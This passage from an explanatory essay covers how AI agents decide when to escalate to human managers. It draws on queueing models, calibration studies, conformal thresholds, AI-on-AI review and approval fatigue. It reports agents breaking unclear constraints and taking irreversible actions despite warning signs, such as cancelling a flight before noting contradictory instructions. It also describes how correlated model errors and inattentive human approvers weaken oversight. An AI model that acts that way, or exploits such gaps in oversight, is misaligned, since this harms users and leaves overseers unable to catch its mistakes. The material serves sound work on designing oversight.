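| One unit of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |
| One unit of other work, but no searching after asking | 3.60 | 4.00 |

An agent with no other work should search for the answer before asking a human, because searching delays nothing else. If it still has to calculate what the goods will cost on arrival, a search would delay that, so it should ask at once and do the calculation while the human answers. If she turns out to be away, it should search first and calculate later.

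In the third row, the software doesn't let an agent search once it has asked. Asking then means giving up on the records, so the agent does better to search first. Letting it search and withdraw its question lowers the expected cost from 3.60 to 3.55, but the human then has to answer 75% of the time instead of 50%. This is because the agent now asks even when a search would have found the fact, and half the time she answers before it has searched.

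A company that judged its software only by how rarely it interrupted people would reject this improvement. But the improvement saves only 1.4% and uses 50% more of the human's answering time. The saving disappears if an answer costs 1.2 instead of 1. If other agents were waiting for the human, each answer could easily cost more than 1.2, and the agent would again do better to search first.

In Wang and colleagues' model, one more unit of other work increased the number of questions the human should answer in at least 88% of the settings they examined with repeated searches. The option to withdraw questions lowered costs in every setting and increased the number of answers in 19% to 40% of settings.

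### Which question to answer first

When several agents share a human, even an agent that plans perfectly for its own job can get in the others' way. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with three jobs that have no other work left:

| Job | Cost of delay per period | Chance that a search finds the fact |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

The human is always available and can answer one question per period. A search costs 0.01, an interruption 0.05 and an answer 0.05. The expected total cost depends on whom she helps first:

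| Jobs waiting | A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | n/a |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

When only A and B are waiting, she should help A first because A is urgent. B can search in the meantime. Its search will probably fail, but making B wait another period does little harm.

When C joins, she should help B first. If she helped A first, there would be a 90% chance that B and C would both still need her afterward, and C would have to wait for B. If she helps B while A searches, there is a 75% chance that A finds its fact, and then she can go straight from B to C. Nothing about A or B has changed, so no score that rates each job by itself can give the right order in both cases.

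This differs from some earlier research on robots. According to Wang and colleagues, Abhinav Dahiya and colleagues worked out conditions in 2022 under which an operator can rely on a separate priority score for each robot. Here, an agent that searches can remove its own need for help, so the best order for the human to help agents in depends on what every other agent might find.

Calculating the best plan for all jobs together soon becomes impractical, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of jobs. Wang and colleagues' Pairwise Coordination Policy instead solves smaller problems exactly. It calculates the total penalty for each job with its own human, and for each pair of jobs sharing one. The difference is the pair's sharing penalty. Suppose two jobs can't continue without the human, who is available half the time, and each period of delay adds a penalty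 of 4 for one job and 1 for the other. She should help the more urgent one first. The other then waits two extra periods on average, so the sharing penalty is 2. In each period, the policy adds up these sharing penalties and chooses the actions with the lowest expected total penalty.

In 864 simulated cases with three or four jobs each, the policy cost 0.07% more than the best possible plan on average, and 1.87% more at worst. It cost 18% less than always asking about the most urgent job without searching, 29% less than searching once and then asking, and 31% less than asking in random order. Asking without searching was 6% worse than the best plan when the human was always available, but 60% worse when she was available a quarter of the time.

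Most of these savings come from choosing well between searching and asking the human, and only a small part comes from coordination between jobs. A policy that did the same calculations for each job but ignored competition for the human cost only about 1% more than the pairwise policy. In larger simulations, the savings from coordination grew with the number of jobs, from 2.3% with four to 12.1% with 48. Coordination would therefore help a company with dozens of agents per person more than a person with three agents, who could do without it.

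Wang and colleagues also tested the policies on purchasing tasks, using agents that ran OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and a scripted human. When the human was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, coordination saved 11% on average. Results varied a lot among the ten trials, but the average was close to the 9% their model had predicted. With coordination, the agents searched 3.6 times per trial instead of never, and asked three questions instead of four. Coordination made no difference when the human was always available and searches were expensive.

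The agents in these trials recognized all 91 sets of documents that contained the missing fact and rejected all 276 that didn't, so the trials provide little evidence about agents that misread what they find. In the model, too, every answer and every successful search is correct. An agent that trusted an outdated record would stop asking too early, and a manager who misunderstood a question would misdirect it.

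The policy also needs estimates of how likely searches are to succeed and how often the human is available. When Wang and colleagues gave it wrong values, its average distance from the best plan rose from 0.10% to at most 0.74%, though in the worst case it reached 10%. When the estimate of the human's availability was too low, the policy did worse than the one that ignored competition for her time. In practice, her availability would also be less random than in the model, since people tend to answer several questions in a row.

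### When exceptions arrive together

In both models, agents' questions arise independently of one another. In practice, a single event can make many agents unsure at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that the power failures affected 130,000 customers at one point, and described cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

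Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation that a choice is safe. According to Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requested confirmation at once that the requests backed up, and delayed responses added to the congestion on already overwhelmed streets. When officials urged people to stay off the roads, Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

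Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. It has since begun giving cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. The change is right if people nearly always confirmed the car's plan, because the requests then achieved very little, but if people often corrected the car, fewer requests will mean more mistakes in the next outage. Waymo doesn't say how often a person's response changed a car's decision, or how long the cars waited.

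A company can't see this danger in its average load. Suppose the manager's 16 agents, which normally take up 80% of her time, all get stuck at once because a supplier has changed its order form. Their questions amount to 80 minutes of work. If ordinary questions keep arriving at the usual rate, she has only one minute in five for the backlog, so she needs 400 minutes on average to clear it.

She could deal with the new form in five minutes if the software recognized that all 16 agents were asking the same thing. Her answer would then need more care than usual, because a mistake would affect 16 purchases. San Francisco's intersections differ, but the cars' uncertainty had a common cause, and Waymo's update gives the whole fleet information about that cause.

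Agents should normally escalate less when human time becomes scarce. OpenTable's customer-service agents, for example, can escalate less when few staff are on duty. This is riskier during a surge in requests for help, because whatever made the agents ask may also have made them more likely to be wrong. A company therefore has to decide in advance which agents may act alone when nobody can answer, and which should stop.

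### What an agent can do while it waits

An agent should usually continue with any work that doesn't depend on the answer, and search the records when that work runs out. But it shouldn't start a new job just to keep busy if that job is likely to produce another question for the same manager. When the manager is already busy 90% of the time, the new question could cause other agents hours of waiting, which does more harm than leaving one agent idle. The agent should withdraw its question as soon as the answer no longer matters, for example because the supplier has sold out.

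Sometimes an agent can act on its best guess and undo the step later. Wang and colleagues suggest adding this option to their model. Suppose a quote is about to expire and the manager can't answer in time. The agent thinks there is a 70% chance that she would approve the order. Missing the quote costs $500 if she would have approved, and canceling the order costs $200 if she wouldn't have. Waiting costs $350 on average and ordering costs $60, so the agent should order if it is allowed to place cancelable orders.

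A step is reversible only if the answer comes before the chance to undo it runs out. In the M/M/1 model with five-minute answers, the probability that a question waits longer than t minutes is

ρe^(−(1−ρ)t/5)

If the supplier accepts cancellations for two hours, the manager will start on the question too late in less than 1% of cases at 80% load, 8% at 90% and 29% at 95%. An order that is safe to guess on when she has few questions waiting can therefore be risky when she is busy. An agent could reduce the risk by telling her when the cancellation period ends, so that she or a triage agent can move the question up the queue.

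Undoing a guess can also become harder while the agent waits. If a coding agent guesses which time zone a sales report should use and keeps that setting in one place, it can change one line when the answer comes. If it builds ten more reports on the same guess, it may have to redo all of them. It should start with the parts that would be easiest to change, and it shouldn't send out any of the reports until the human answers.

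An agent should pause when a wrong step could do serious, irreversible harm, or when it lacks permission to continue. It shouldn't treat silence as permission, however long the manager takes to reply. But whether pausing is safe depends on where the agent stops. A taxi can wait at the side of the road for an hour, but in the middle of an intersection it blocks other cars and perhaps an ambulance. A software agent can face a similar problem halfway through moving customer records between databases. It should ask before it begins such an operation. If a doubt comes up in the middle, it should first reach a point where it can stop safely, by finishing or reversing the current step. If no such point exists, the company needs somebody who can answer at once, or a rule for what the agent should do without an answer.

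Small questions that can wait are best saved up and asked together. In the earlier example, a check on office supplies gained $6 after the cost of the manager's time, but interrupting her cost $13.75 on average. It therefore takes three checks, which together gain $18, to justify an interruption. If a new check comes up every hour and each order loses $1 for every hour it waits, the first order loses $2 and the second loses $1, so the company still comes out $1.25 ahead.

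The number of questions to ask at once that minimizes the total loss is roughly √(2K/D), where K is the loss from one interruption and D is the loss from holding one question until the next comes up. Firms use the same formula to decide how much stock to order at a time. Here it gives about five questions. If the manager checks in at regular times anyway, her agents can have their questions ready when she does, and K is close to zero. But if all 16 agents save their questions for four o'clock, they create a surge, so it helps if the software sorts and merges the questions first. An urgent question shouldn't wait for a batch, but an agent that has to interrupt her with one may as well also ask the small questions it has been saving.

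## Noticing that a case is an exception

The worker in Garicano's model always knows when he has failed, but an AI agent can order the wrong parts without realizing it, and the manager may find out only when they arrive.

Such a case is an unrecognized exception. In a recognized exception, the AI suspects that it can't settle the case correctly and escalates it. The AI can also raise a false alarm by escalating a case that it would have got right. (An agent may also notice a problem and choose not to escalate; see "Different aims and decisions reserved for humans".)

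Suppose a company's agents handle 1,000 purchases and would get 100 of them wrong if left alone:

| | Escalated | Not escalated |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent's order is wrong** | 70 recognized exceptions | 30 unrecognized exceptions |
| **The agent's order is right** | 45 false alarms | 855 routine cases |

Of the 115 cases escalated to the manager, 70 (61%) are real failures, which she corrects. She would probably be pleased with these agents, since most of their escalations are warranted. But she can't learn from these cases about the 30 failures that the agents didn't escalate.

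### Auditing what the agent didn't flag

The manager can look for the missing failures by checking a random sample of the 885 orders that the agents didn't escalate. About one in 30 of these is wrong, so checking an escalated order is about 18 times as likely to turn up a failure.

She might do better to make the agents escalate more readily. Suppose a lower threshold brings her another 150 orders, of which 15 are wrong. That is one failure for every ten checks, three times the rate in a random audit. But no threshold will catch errors in orders where the agent is fully confident. Random audits can, and they also show roughly how many failures the agents miss. The estimate is rough because failures are rare. An audit of 100 orders would find between one and seven failures about 19 times out of 20, so her estimate of the total missed could be anywhere from 9 to 62.

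As the AI improves, each failure takes longer to find. In the table below, the agents always flag 70% of their failures and 5% of their correct orders, and each check takes three minutes:

| Orders the agents get wrong | Escalations that are real failures | Checks per unflagged failure found | Hours per unflagged failure found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 30 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 42% | 61 | 3 |
| 1% | 12% | 315 | 16 |
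| 0.1% | 1.4% | 3,165 | 158 |

If the manager's time is worth $6 a minute, finding one unflagged failure costs about $530 when the agents get 10% of orders wrong, and about $5,700 when they get 1% wrong. The company is still better off with the more accurate agents, because three failures per 1,000 orders go unflagged instead of 30. But audits that used to pay for themselves may now cost more than they save, and an audit of 100 orders would find no unflagged failures almost three times out of four.

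A larger share of the escalations are also false alarms. When the agents get only 1% of orders wrong, seven out of eight escalations are false alarms, even though the agents tell right orders from wrong ones as well as before. A manager who sees mostly false alarms may stop looking closely (see "How well people judge when they see only the exceptions").

### Adding checks to the span

Checking takes up the manager's time whether or not she finds anything. If she checks a share v of all output and each check takes time t, the number of agents she can support is

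n = 1 / [h(1 − z) + vt]

As before, h is the helping cost, z is the share of problems the AI solves, and the formula assumes that agents escalate exactly the cases they can't solve. The agents in the example escalate 11.5% of orders rather than 10%, because their false alarms outnumber the failures they miss, so they would need slightly more of her time than the formula gives.

With h = 0.1 and t = 0.05, her span is as follows:

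| Problems the AI solves | No checks | 10% of output checked | All output checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 67 | 16.7 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 167 | 19.6 |
| 99.9% | 10,000 | 196 | 20.0 |

Better AI would raise the span without limit if she checked nothing, but checks cap it at 1/(vt), which is 200 agents if she checks a tenth of the output and 20 if she checks everything. Going from 99% to 99.9% then hardly changes how many agents she can support. Quicker checks would help much more, for example if the agent showed where in the supplier's document it found each figure.

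A company can raise the limit by checking a smaller share of orders, but it first needs evidence that this is safe. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of unflagged orders are wrong, it needs about 300 random checks in a row that find no errors. For 0.1%, it needs about 3,000. These numbers don't depend on how many orders the company places, so a large company can get the same assurance by checking a smaller share of its orders. A company can also pool the results from agents that use the same model, since they tend to make the same mistakes. It has to start again when it changes the model or gives the agents a new kind of purchase.

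### When workers have to check everything

In *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) model a knowledge hierarchy in which checking takes time. In the main case, an AI does the easier tasks. Human workers check all of its output, redo what it got wrong, and do the harder tasks. Experts help the workers with problems they can't solve. The span in this model is the number of human workers per expert, not the number of agents per human.

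If the AI does a share a of the tasks and gets a share e of those wrong, the human working time per task is

(1 − a) + (t + eb)a

where t is the time to check one of the AI's answers and b is the time to redo it. A person needs one unit of time to do a task from scratch. Using the AI saves working time only if t + eb is less than 1. If a check takes 0.4 and redoing takes 0.8, the AI saves time as long as it gets fewer than 75% of its tasks wrong.

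Xu and colleagues find that this kind of automation makes firms want more knowledgeable workers, for two reasons. Someone who checks the AI's work has to understand every task the AI does. The firm also needs fewer workers, so it costs less to make them all more knowledgeable, and knowledgeable workers take fewer questions to the experts. A more reliable AI strengthens this second effect, so it may lead firms to want workers who know even more.

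The span first falls and then rises as the AI takes over more tasks. The following figures come from their formulas, with costs from one of their illustrations and an AI that gets 25% of its tasks wrong:

| Tasks the AI does | Workers needed per task | Share of problems a worker can solve | Workers per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 41% | 3.4 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 51% | 3.3 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 80% | 6.8 |
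| 90% | 0.64 | 90% | 12.8 |

At first the firm needs fewer workers but nearly as many experts, so the number of workers per expert falls. Later the workers know so much that they rarely have to ask, and the number rises. With these costs the initial fall is tiny, so the lasting rise matters more.

How knowledgeable a firm wants its workers to be depends on how it uses the AI. It wants less knowledgeable workers if the AI helps them solve problems instead of taking tasks from them, or if the AI does or speeds up the experts' work. The span still falls and then rises in all of these cases. Xu and colleagues assume that workers check everything and that a worker who knows enough always spots any mistake. They also treat the AI's error rate as separate from the range of tasks it can do, though they report similar results when more capable AI makes fewer errors.

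A purchasing department that followed the model would keep its senior buyers and ask its junior ones to know more than they do now. But junior buyers usually become senior by spending some years placing the orders that the AI now places.

### Whether AI can tell when it has failed

How much checking a company needs depends on how well its agents recognize their own failures. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this on 100 difficult programming tasks with GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. After a model had written a solution, another agent running the same model inspected it and estimated the chance that it worked. All three were far too confident:

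| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Overconfidence by itself is fairly easy to correct. If an agent estimates a 73% chance of success but succeeds 35% of the time, a company can use past results to rescale the agent's estimates. The low AUROC scores in the last column are a worse problem. AUROC is the chance that an agent gives a randomly chosen success a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. These models did little better than guessing. If an agent is equally confident in its good and bad work, no confidence threshold can separate them. The purchasing agents in the example, which flag 70% of their failures and 5% of their correct orders, would score about 0.83.

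The reviewing agents could read the code but not run it, so they lacked a programmer's quickest way to check whether it worked. An agent that can test its work should recognize more of its failures, but most purchase orders can't be tested in a comparable way until the goods arrive.

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates before and during the work. Agents that had seen only the task and the existing code were slightly better at telling successes from failures than agents that had seen the finished solution, though the differences were small enough to be chance. An agent may become too confident when it sees a solution that looks plausible but is wrong. During the work, Claude's confidence fell on 97% of tasks, and it fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded than on those that failed. If Claude had escalated whenever its confidence fell, it would have escalated nearly every task.

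Telling reviewers to look for bugs helped. In an ordinary review, they gave 72% of failed solutions at least a 70% chance of success. When they looked for bugs, that share fell to 45%. For Claude, the AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the instruction merely lowered every estimate by about the same amount, and rescaling the original estimates gave better-calibrated results.

Showing an agent the results of its earlier attempts can also improve its estimates. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that several leading models became less overconfident and made better decisions with such experience, but all of them remained somewhat overconfident. Models trained to reason at length were no better at predicting their success than other models.

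#### Training an agent to predict failure

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to state at each step how likely it was to finish the task. If it states confidence c, and the outcome Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, it earns a reward of

1 − (c − Y)²

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, c, equals the true chance of success, p, so the model can't gain by stating a higher or lower confidence.

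The model did simple household tasks in a text-based simulation. Training reduced the average gap between its stated confidence and its actual success rate from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the model completed as many tasks as before. But its AUROC in the early steps rose by only 0.05 to 0.10, so training corrected the overall level of confidence much more than it improved the model's ability to pick out failures.

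Hathidara also separated two abilities that a single score combines. The trained model could predict from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at predicting which of several attempts at the same task would fail. A company could use the first ability to send difficult purchases to a person from the start, but it would need the second to catch an agent that is failing at an easy one.

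### Whether agents ask about gaps

An agent that lacks a fact may not notice that it lacks it. In the tests by Trinh and colleagues, agents that could ask a simulated human for the missing facts still failed most tasks, partly because they asked too little and partly because they asked the wrong things:

| Model | Gaps asked about, database tasks | Questions that hit a gap, database tasks | Gaps asked about, programming | Questions that hit a gap, programming |
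|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 55% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 54% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 35% | 26% |

The best model found just over 60% of the gaps in the database tasks, and none found more than 36% in the programming tasks. Because each task had several gaps and the agent had to close them all, finding half of them rarely helped.

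The GPT models tended to start work without noticing that anything was missing. Gemini asked about many of the gaps in the database tasks, but it also asked many broad or irrelevant questions. Telling agents to ask more can't fix both problems. Trinh and colleagues improved a smaller model by rewarding it both for finding gaps and for avoiding irrelevant questions. It also completed more tasks, and training it on one kind of task helped with the other, which suggests that it had learned something general about recognizing what it could not work out for itself.

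#### Gaps that don't stop the work

Agents are especially likely to miss a gap if they can finish the job without filling it. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 computer tasks and made six incomplete versions of each by blurring or removing the goal, the context or the constraints. It tested five models in four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), in 20,160 runs.

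| What the instructions lacked | Runs that finished the task | Runs that kept to the constraints | Runs that did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77% | 99% | 77% |
| The goal | 14% | 93% | 13% |
| The context | 21% | 92% | 19% |
| A clear statement of the constraints | 72% | 47% | 34% |
| Any statement of the constraints | 78% | 5% | 0% |

Agents without a goal usually got stuck, while those with unclear constraints usually finished the task but broke a rule. The last row is a harsh test, because agents can hardly obey a rule they haven't been told about. In the fairer test in the row above, the instructions mentioned a restriction without making clear what it covered, and agents broke it in more than half of the runs.

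Agents rarely asked about unclear constraints. Huang and colleagues didn't answer the agents' questions, but they used results from the complete versions of the same tasks to estimate the effect of full answers. Success would have risen from 13% to 37% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3% when the constraints were missing, because agents never asked about most of the constraints they missed.

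The harness strongly affected how often agents asked for clarification. They did so in 27% of incomplete runs with one harness and 9% to 11% with the other three. A company that wants its agents to ask more may therefore not need a different model.

#### Warning signs that agents pass over

Other failures happen after the agent has seen clear evidence that it should stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair. The other task is almost identical, but one change means the agent should refuse or ask, for example because two records contradict each other or a checking tool has failed. An agent that always acts or always asks gets no pairs right.

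Seventeen models attempted pairs of tasks, each with one task where the model should act and one where it should hold back. They got 81% right when they should have acted and 59% when they should have held back. The best model got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. Models did best when they lacked a tool they needed and worst when pieces of evidence conflicted. A model that completed the task that called for action was, if anything, slightly less likely to stop on the other task in the pair.

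When the warning sign appeared only during the work, the agent had seen it in a tool's output before failing in 74% of the failures. In one task, seven models canceled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Models were also no more careful when a task would change something than when it only asked for a report, although an agent should be more willing to ask when a mistake would be irreversible.

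The newest models in the test were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and stronger ones have appeared since. Successive Claude and Gemini models had become better at holding back, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models had become better at acting but worse at holding back. Progress on unrecognized exceptions therefore seems to depend on whether developers train for it, not just on how capable the models are. Benchmarks also contain far more traps than ordinary work does, so they are little help in judging how often an agent should ask in ordinary work (for Anthropic's data on how often Claude asks, see "How well people judge when they see only the exceptions").

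### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Even if an agent's stated confidence is unreliable, a company can set a threshold based on the agent's record. Conformal prediction does this with a guarantee.

Suppose the agent has to choose a customs heading, and the company has 99 past purchases for which it knows the right one. For each purchase, the agent gives every possible heading a probability. The company then ranks the 99 probabilities that the agent gave to the right headings, from highest to lowest. If it wants a 90% guarantee, it takes the 90th number, say 30%, as its cutoff.

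For a new purchase, the agent lists every heading it gives at least 30%. If only one heading qualifies, it goes ahead. If two qualify, say at 60% and 35%, it asks a customs specialist to choose between them. If none qualifies, it hands over the whole question. In general, with n past cases and a tolerated miss rate α, the cutoff is the number in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The list will contain the right heading at least 90% of the time if the new purchase is the same sort as the 99 old ones. When ranked with them, the new purchase is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the top 90. This holds even if the agent's probabilities are inaccurate, since an agent that is always too confident ends up with a different cutoff.

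But it does require the new case to be like the old ones. Statisticians call this exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases doesn't affect how likely the data are. A new regulation or an unfamiliar supplier can break it. So can an agent's own actions, because what it encounters late in a job depends on what it did earlier. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the later steps of a job may therefore differ from the ones used to set the threshold, and that well-calibrated individual steps don't guarantee a well-calibrated job. The past cases also have to be a fair sample. If the company knows the right answer only for orders that agents escalated, it will set its threshold from unusually hard cases, unless it also audits a random sample of the other orders.

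The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases, so the error rate can be higher among the cases the agent settles alone. Suppose the agent acts alone on half of its purchases, and the lists it sends to the specialist always contain the right heading. It could be wrong on 20% of the purchases it handles alone and still meet the 90% guarantee.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, applied conformal prediction to multiple-choice questions from eight subjects. Three AI models debated each question and gave probabilities for the answers, and the system escalated the question unless exactly one answer qualified. After the debate, all three models agreed on the wrong answer to 586 of 4,158 questions. With a 95% target, the system escalated 82% of these, but also 32% of the 3,434 questions on which the models agreed on the right answer. A human reviewer would have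 received about 480 wrong answers and 1,095 false alarms.

The method can't make up for models that fail to detect their own errors. In law, it met its guarantee by escalating almost every question, including 96% of those the models had unanimously answered correctly. In mathematics, it let the system act alone on nearly every question and flagged only four of the 35 that the models had unanimously got wrong.

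Escalating whenever the models gave their top answer a probability below 95% worked about as well as conformal prediction, flagging 79% of the wrong answers and 27% of the right ones. Conformal prediction adds the guarantee and a short list for the reviewer to choose from. A list is useful for customs headings, but it is harder to see what it would contain for a whole purchase order, which can be wrong in any number of ways.

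### A second AI as a middle layer

Human checks are expensive, so companies increasingly have one AI check another's work. In Ide and Talamàs's model, a copy of the same AI would be useless for this. If an agent chooses the wrong customs heading because it lacks a rule, its copy will lack the same rule and approve the order.

However, real models don't always use what they know. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that most models often fail to correct mistakes in their own output but correct the same mistakes when someone else shows them. A fresh copy of a model can therefore catch slips such as a misplaced decimal point. But the reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study ran the same model as the agents they reviewed and did poorly, which suggests that this kind of review has limits.

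A different model is more useful if it makes different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two AIs accept the same false claim. If they accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

In the purchasing example, the agents miss 30 of their 100 failures. Suppose a second AI would also miss 30 if it checked all 100. The number that both miss depends on the correlation:

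| Correlation between their errors | Failures that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 15 |
| 0.77 | 25 |
| 1 | 30 |

Two reviewers who each catch 70% of failures might therefore catch 91% between them, or no more than one of them would alone.

The correlation between today's models is well above zero. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, when the three models predicted beforehand whether an attempt would succeed, they all agreed on 87% of tasks. Only 13% of these shared predictions were right, so a manager who took agreement as a sign of safety would have been misled.

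Choosing a checker from another developer may only slightly reduce the errors that both models miss. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same underlying architecture, make more similar errors. But when Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 models by reading their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, while the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the same models another way, that share rose slightly. The share depended at least as much on each model's accuracy as on whether the models came from different families, so a company should usually choose the more accurate checker over the more different one.

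*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports a strong tendency for more capable models to make more similar mistakes. Suppose two models improve until each misses only ten failures in 100, while the correlation between their errors rises from 0.3 to 0.77. Together they miss about eight, down from 15, so the company is safer. But the second model now catches only about two of the ten failures that the first one misses, whereas the earlier checker caught half. The case for the extra layer therefore weakens as the models improve.

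#### Finding shared errors without a human

A company can detect some shared errors without knowing any right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model separately about two statements of which exactly one must be true, such as "This solvent needs an import permit" and "This solvent does not need an import permit". A model that accepts both is wrong about one. If two models each accept both statements in the same six pairs out of 100, they share at least six errors.

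When applied to models' written answers, this check exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the data. The rest were consistent mistakes, in which both models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one. These look exactly like correct answers, so somebody still has to audit them.

#### Layers in use

Some systems have several layers of AI. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, a medical system by Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), AI agents play roles such as nurse, physician and specialist, and pass risky or complicated cases upward. It did better than other arrangements of AI agents on most of the paper's safety tests. With feedback from clinicians, its accuracy at judging how urgently patients needed care rose from 40% to 60%. It often escalated to a human when its agents were confident but judged the risk to be high, which is sensible when agents'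 confidence is not a reliable sign that they are right.

A middle layer can check an agent without knowing more than the agent does. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, uses a small, fast model to review some of its agents' actions before they run. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that this reviewer judges whether an action fits what the user asked for and how much harm it could do, not whether the code is good. It can open files to find out. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and sends its reasons back to the agent, which can often find a safer way to continue. Users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats.

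These early figures from the company show that an AI layer can keep most questions away from people. Gomes and McPeak don't say how many harmful actions the reviewer let through, which matters because a reviewer that approved everything would also never interrupt anyone.

A company that adds such a layer still has to audit what gets past it, and the audit becomes harder. In the purchasing example, suppose a second AI checks the 885 orders that the agents didn't escalate. It catches 15 of the 30 remaining failures and raises false alarms on 5% of the correct orders. The manager then needs about 55 random checks to find a failure, instead of 30, and the failures still left are ones that both AIs missed.

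## How well people judge when they see only the exceptions

An escalation helps only if the person who receives it judges the case well. The calculations have assumed that the procurement manager corrects 90% of the errors she checks, however many cases she sees. But she may get so many requests that she approves them without reading them. She may receive a case so late that she lacks the context to correct it. And over the years she may lose her skill, because the agents do the ordinary work that kept it up. Sending her fewer requests should make her approvals more careful, but it also gives her less practice.

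### Approving without reading

When people have to approve an agent's actions repeatedly, they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Claude Code is the company's programming agent, and until August 2026 it asked most users for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to that post, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

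A high approval rate doesn't prove that anyone was careless, because if 97 commands in 100 are harmless, a careful reader will approve 97 of them. We need to know what people do with a request they should refuse, and Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

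Fatigue could explain the decline, but testers who click through everything may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts. Even early on, five out of six testers approved the dangerous command, so fatigue can't be the main reason they approved it. They also had less to lose in a test environment than they would with their own files. Anthropic published the result to support a change to its product, which now relies on an automated reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands.

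People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). In that study, 34 participants reviewed actions one at a time. Each saw seven actions that went beyond the task, and overall they let through 40% of these. They may have read more carefully because bad requests were common enough to make reading worthwhile, though the two studies differ in many other ways. If that is the reason, a manager will read less carefully as her agents improve, because a larger share of what they send her will be false alarms.

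The form of the request also affects how people respond. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of permission requests. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, which users often have an opinion about, while a command may tell them very little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was too uninformative to judge. One prompt was a request to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine but permits whatever code the file contains.

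*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts should show whether and how the user can undo an action. It also points out that repeated approvals may reflect habit or a deadline rather than growing trust. This is a problem for any agent that learns a manager's preferences from her past decisions, because it would treat approvals she gave without reading as evidence of what she likes.

If the manager pays less attention as requests increase, escalating more can catch fewer errors. Suppose she catches 90% of errors when she reviews 50 orders a day, but only 40% when she reviews 200. The 50 riskiest orders contain 30 errors and the next 150 contain another 20. She catches 27 errors if she reviews only the riskiest 50 orders, but 20 if she reviews all 200. An extra escalation therefore makes her judge the other cases less well, as well as delaying them. A company can find out how many escalations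 it takes for her judgment to start getting worse by planting a few wrong orders among them, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands, and withdrawing the planted orders before they reach a supplier.

### From approving to monitoring

Many users turn the prompts off. According to Anthropic's August figures, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

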